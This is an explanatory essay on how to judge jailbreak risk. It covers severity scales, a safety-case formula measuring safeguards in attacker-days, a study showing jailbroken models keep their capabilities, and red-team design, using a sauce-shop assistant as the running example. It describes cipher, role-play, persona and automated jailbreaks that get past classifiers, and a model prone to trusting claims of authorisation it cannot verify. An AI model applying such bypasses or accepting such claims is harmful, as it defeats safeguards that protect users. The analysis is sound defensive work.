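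Afterwards, Anthropic published a draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). The score depends on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker can find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0 regardless of the other factors. For example, a jailbreak that revealed the Log4Shell software flaw in December 2021, before any tool could find it, would have been serious, but today it would score 0 because every scanner detects the flaw.

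Measuring harm against what attackers already have is sensible for a single decision, but across an industry it lets the least careful company set the baseline. Once one widely available model gives attackers a capability, every other developer can describe the same leak in its own model as harmless.

The choice of definition can also create false assurance. When a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, the company told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak would have to bypass the core safeguards and provide meaningful help. The broader definition used here also covers minor help. Both definitions are useful, but "no serious jailbreak found" is a much weaker claim than "no jailbreak found".

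### Estimating the risk in days of work

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists its parts as objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. Clymer and colleagues, some of them from UK AISI, wrote one for a hypothetical assistant with safety training, request and exchange filters, account bans and a bounty for jailbreaks. They measure safeguards mainly by how much of an attacker's time they use up.

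The expected harm per year is

a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. Safeguards delay success. If an attacker could put r questions to an unprotected model in r/Q days, getting the same answers from the protected one takes r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the time that red-teamers needed to get past the safeguards.

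Suppose 20 rivals a year want to copy the sauce shop's entire range, which takes 100 answers. An unprotected assistant gives ten useful answers a day, so copying the range takes ten days, and 12 rivals would spend that long. With filters it takes 50 days, and only one rival would persist. If a rival with all the answers has a 30% chance of success, the filters reduce expected successful copies from 3.6 to 0.3 a year. If rivals would make 0.1 successful copies a year just by tasting the sauces, the protected assistant adds 0.2.

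The method also covers what happens if the safeguards collapse. In a simulation with example settings, the risk took three months to cross the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a developer who could repair or withdraw the assistant within one month would have enough time.

Both calculations assume that causing harm takes many answers and a long time. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that such a case is hard to make when a few requests are enough. Leaking the shop's single secret recipe is this kind of harm, because one successful painted-wall prompt reveals it and no later patch can make it secret again.

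More generally, a formal argument can make guesses look like measurements. In the example case, experts judge whether the test requests are representative, supply the numbers for the model and decide whether its assumptions are cautious. Clymer and colleagues call the model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, and warn that making every estimate cautious could lead to "crying wolf" and burden companies for no reason. Feakins (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, wants such cases to draw more on established methods from industries like aerospace and nuclear power. Even a rough case is useful if it shows which guess the conclusion depends on, because a critic can then dispute that guess.

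### Whether a jailbroken model is a worse model

One argument for accepting more risk is that jailbreaks make the model's answers worse. A model that has to decode a cipher or keep up an elaborate act has less capacity left for the task, so the attacker may get bad instructions. This loss, which researchers call the jailbreak tax, was large in some earlier tests, including Cunningham and colleagues' test of two disguises on Claude Opus 4.

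In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic measured how much capability newer models lose when jailbroken. They applied 28 jailbreaks to multiple-choice questions from five tests, mostly on biology. Nineteen of the jailbreaks used ciphers, and the other nine used methods such as role-play, injected instructions and optimised strings. For each jailbreak and test, they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score.

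On average, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6, at its maximum reasoning setting, lost 7.7%. The loss also varied by task, averaging 21.8% across all the models on the test that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that mainly needed recall.

Small losses can still matter in a long project. The table assumes that a project needs ten correct answers in a row, that the attacker can't detect errors, and that each model would answer 90% of the questions correctly without a jailbreak.

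| Model and jailbreak | Accuracy lost | Chance of ten correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 0% | 35% |
| Opus 4.6, Boundary Point Jailbreaking | 2% | 28% |
| Opus 4.6, average of all jailbreaks | 7.7% | 16% |
| Haiku 4.5, average of all jailbreaks | 33.1% | 0.6% |

An average jailbreak would more than halve the chance of success even on Opus 4.6. In a preliminary test on a longer task that required the model to act as well as answer, some jailbreaks reduced its performance by 40%. So the argument has some force for long and difficult work. But real attackers can check answers and ask again, which would remove much of the benefit.

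The argument is weakest for the attacks considered here. Every model above Haiku 4.5 lost less than 10% of its accuracy under role-play and other jailbreaks without ciphers. The loss also rose with the amount of text a jailbreak added, so a short persuasive message in ordinary prose would probably reduce accuracy very little.

Filters could still help indirectly by forcing attackers to use ciphers, which can make the model less accurate. Some complex ciphers got 52–92% of harmful biology prompts past Anthropic's classifier but reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated attack that UK AISI developed, avoided this trade-off, getting 92–100% of the prompts through with an accuracy loss of under 5%. The test used only 25 harmful prompts, but the gap is too large for that to matter much. Zhu and colleagues recommend that safety cases not count on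 jailbreaks making a model less capable. Clymer and colleagues' simulation already treats a model whose safeguards have failed as fully capable.

### Whether the testers resemble the attackers

Real attackers outnumber testers, can take as long as they like and share what works, so no test before release can establish premise 5 permanently. Clymer and colleagues therefore keep the red team working throughout the model's use. They pay its members well for getting past the safeguards, give them at least the resources of a novice attacker, and let them buy jailbreaks on black markets.

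The safety case assumes that the attacker is a lone novice with less than $30,000. Anthropic worries about states, and in explaining its biology filters it cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain biological and chemical weapons programs. A safety case built for novices provides no assurance against a state laboratory, however carefully testers carry it out.

Under AISI's guidance, developers address the problem by committing themselves in advance. They should first state the threat, then list the safeguards, gather evidence and plan regular reassessments, and only then decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The guidance covers filters, measures that keep attackers out of the system, and measures that keep safeguards effective over time. It also recommends that third parties gather or review the evidence.

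Outside review helps most when critics can examine the details. Anthropic reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. This is more reassuring than a company's own verdict, but other developers can't tell which threats the finding covers without knowing how long the attackers had and how often they succeeded.

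### A model that already resists persuasion

Suppose the sauce shop has tested its assistant with many persuasive messages, trying each several times, and it never revealed the recipe. The shop may infer that a filter for persuasive wording would have few benefits at present and would cause some false refusals. If the assistant also refused the plain request every time it was tested, the shop may infer that a summariser could work, because it relies on that refusal.

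The shop can't infer anything about Old Marta or the town with painted walls, so it still has to test matched role-play and virtualisation prompts. It also has to test a persona combined with persuasion, because a persona that achieved almost nothing alone made persuasion considerably stronger on GPT-4o. If its persuasion tests used only single messages, it needs to test conversations too.

Suppose invented scenes then succeed on 30% of goals, and an exchange classifier reduces this to 3%. The classifier satisfies premise 2 even if it has no effect on persuasion attacks. The shop should next count how many harmless stories the classifier blocks, because these mistakes would mostly affect customers who enjoy talking to Marta. The shop should also let attackers revise their prompts against the full system before it accepts the 3% figure.

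The persuasion result applies only to the version of the model that was tested. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the underlying model is somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation it can't verify. At the shop, it would be more likely to trust a customer who pretends to be a food inspector. If the shop passes flagged messages to a cheaper assistant, it has to test that assistant against persuasion too.
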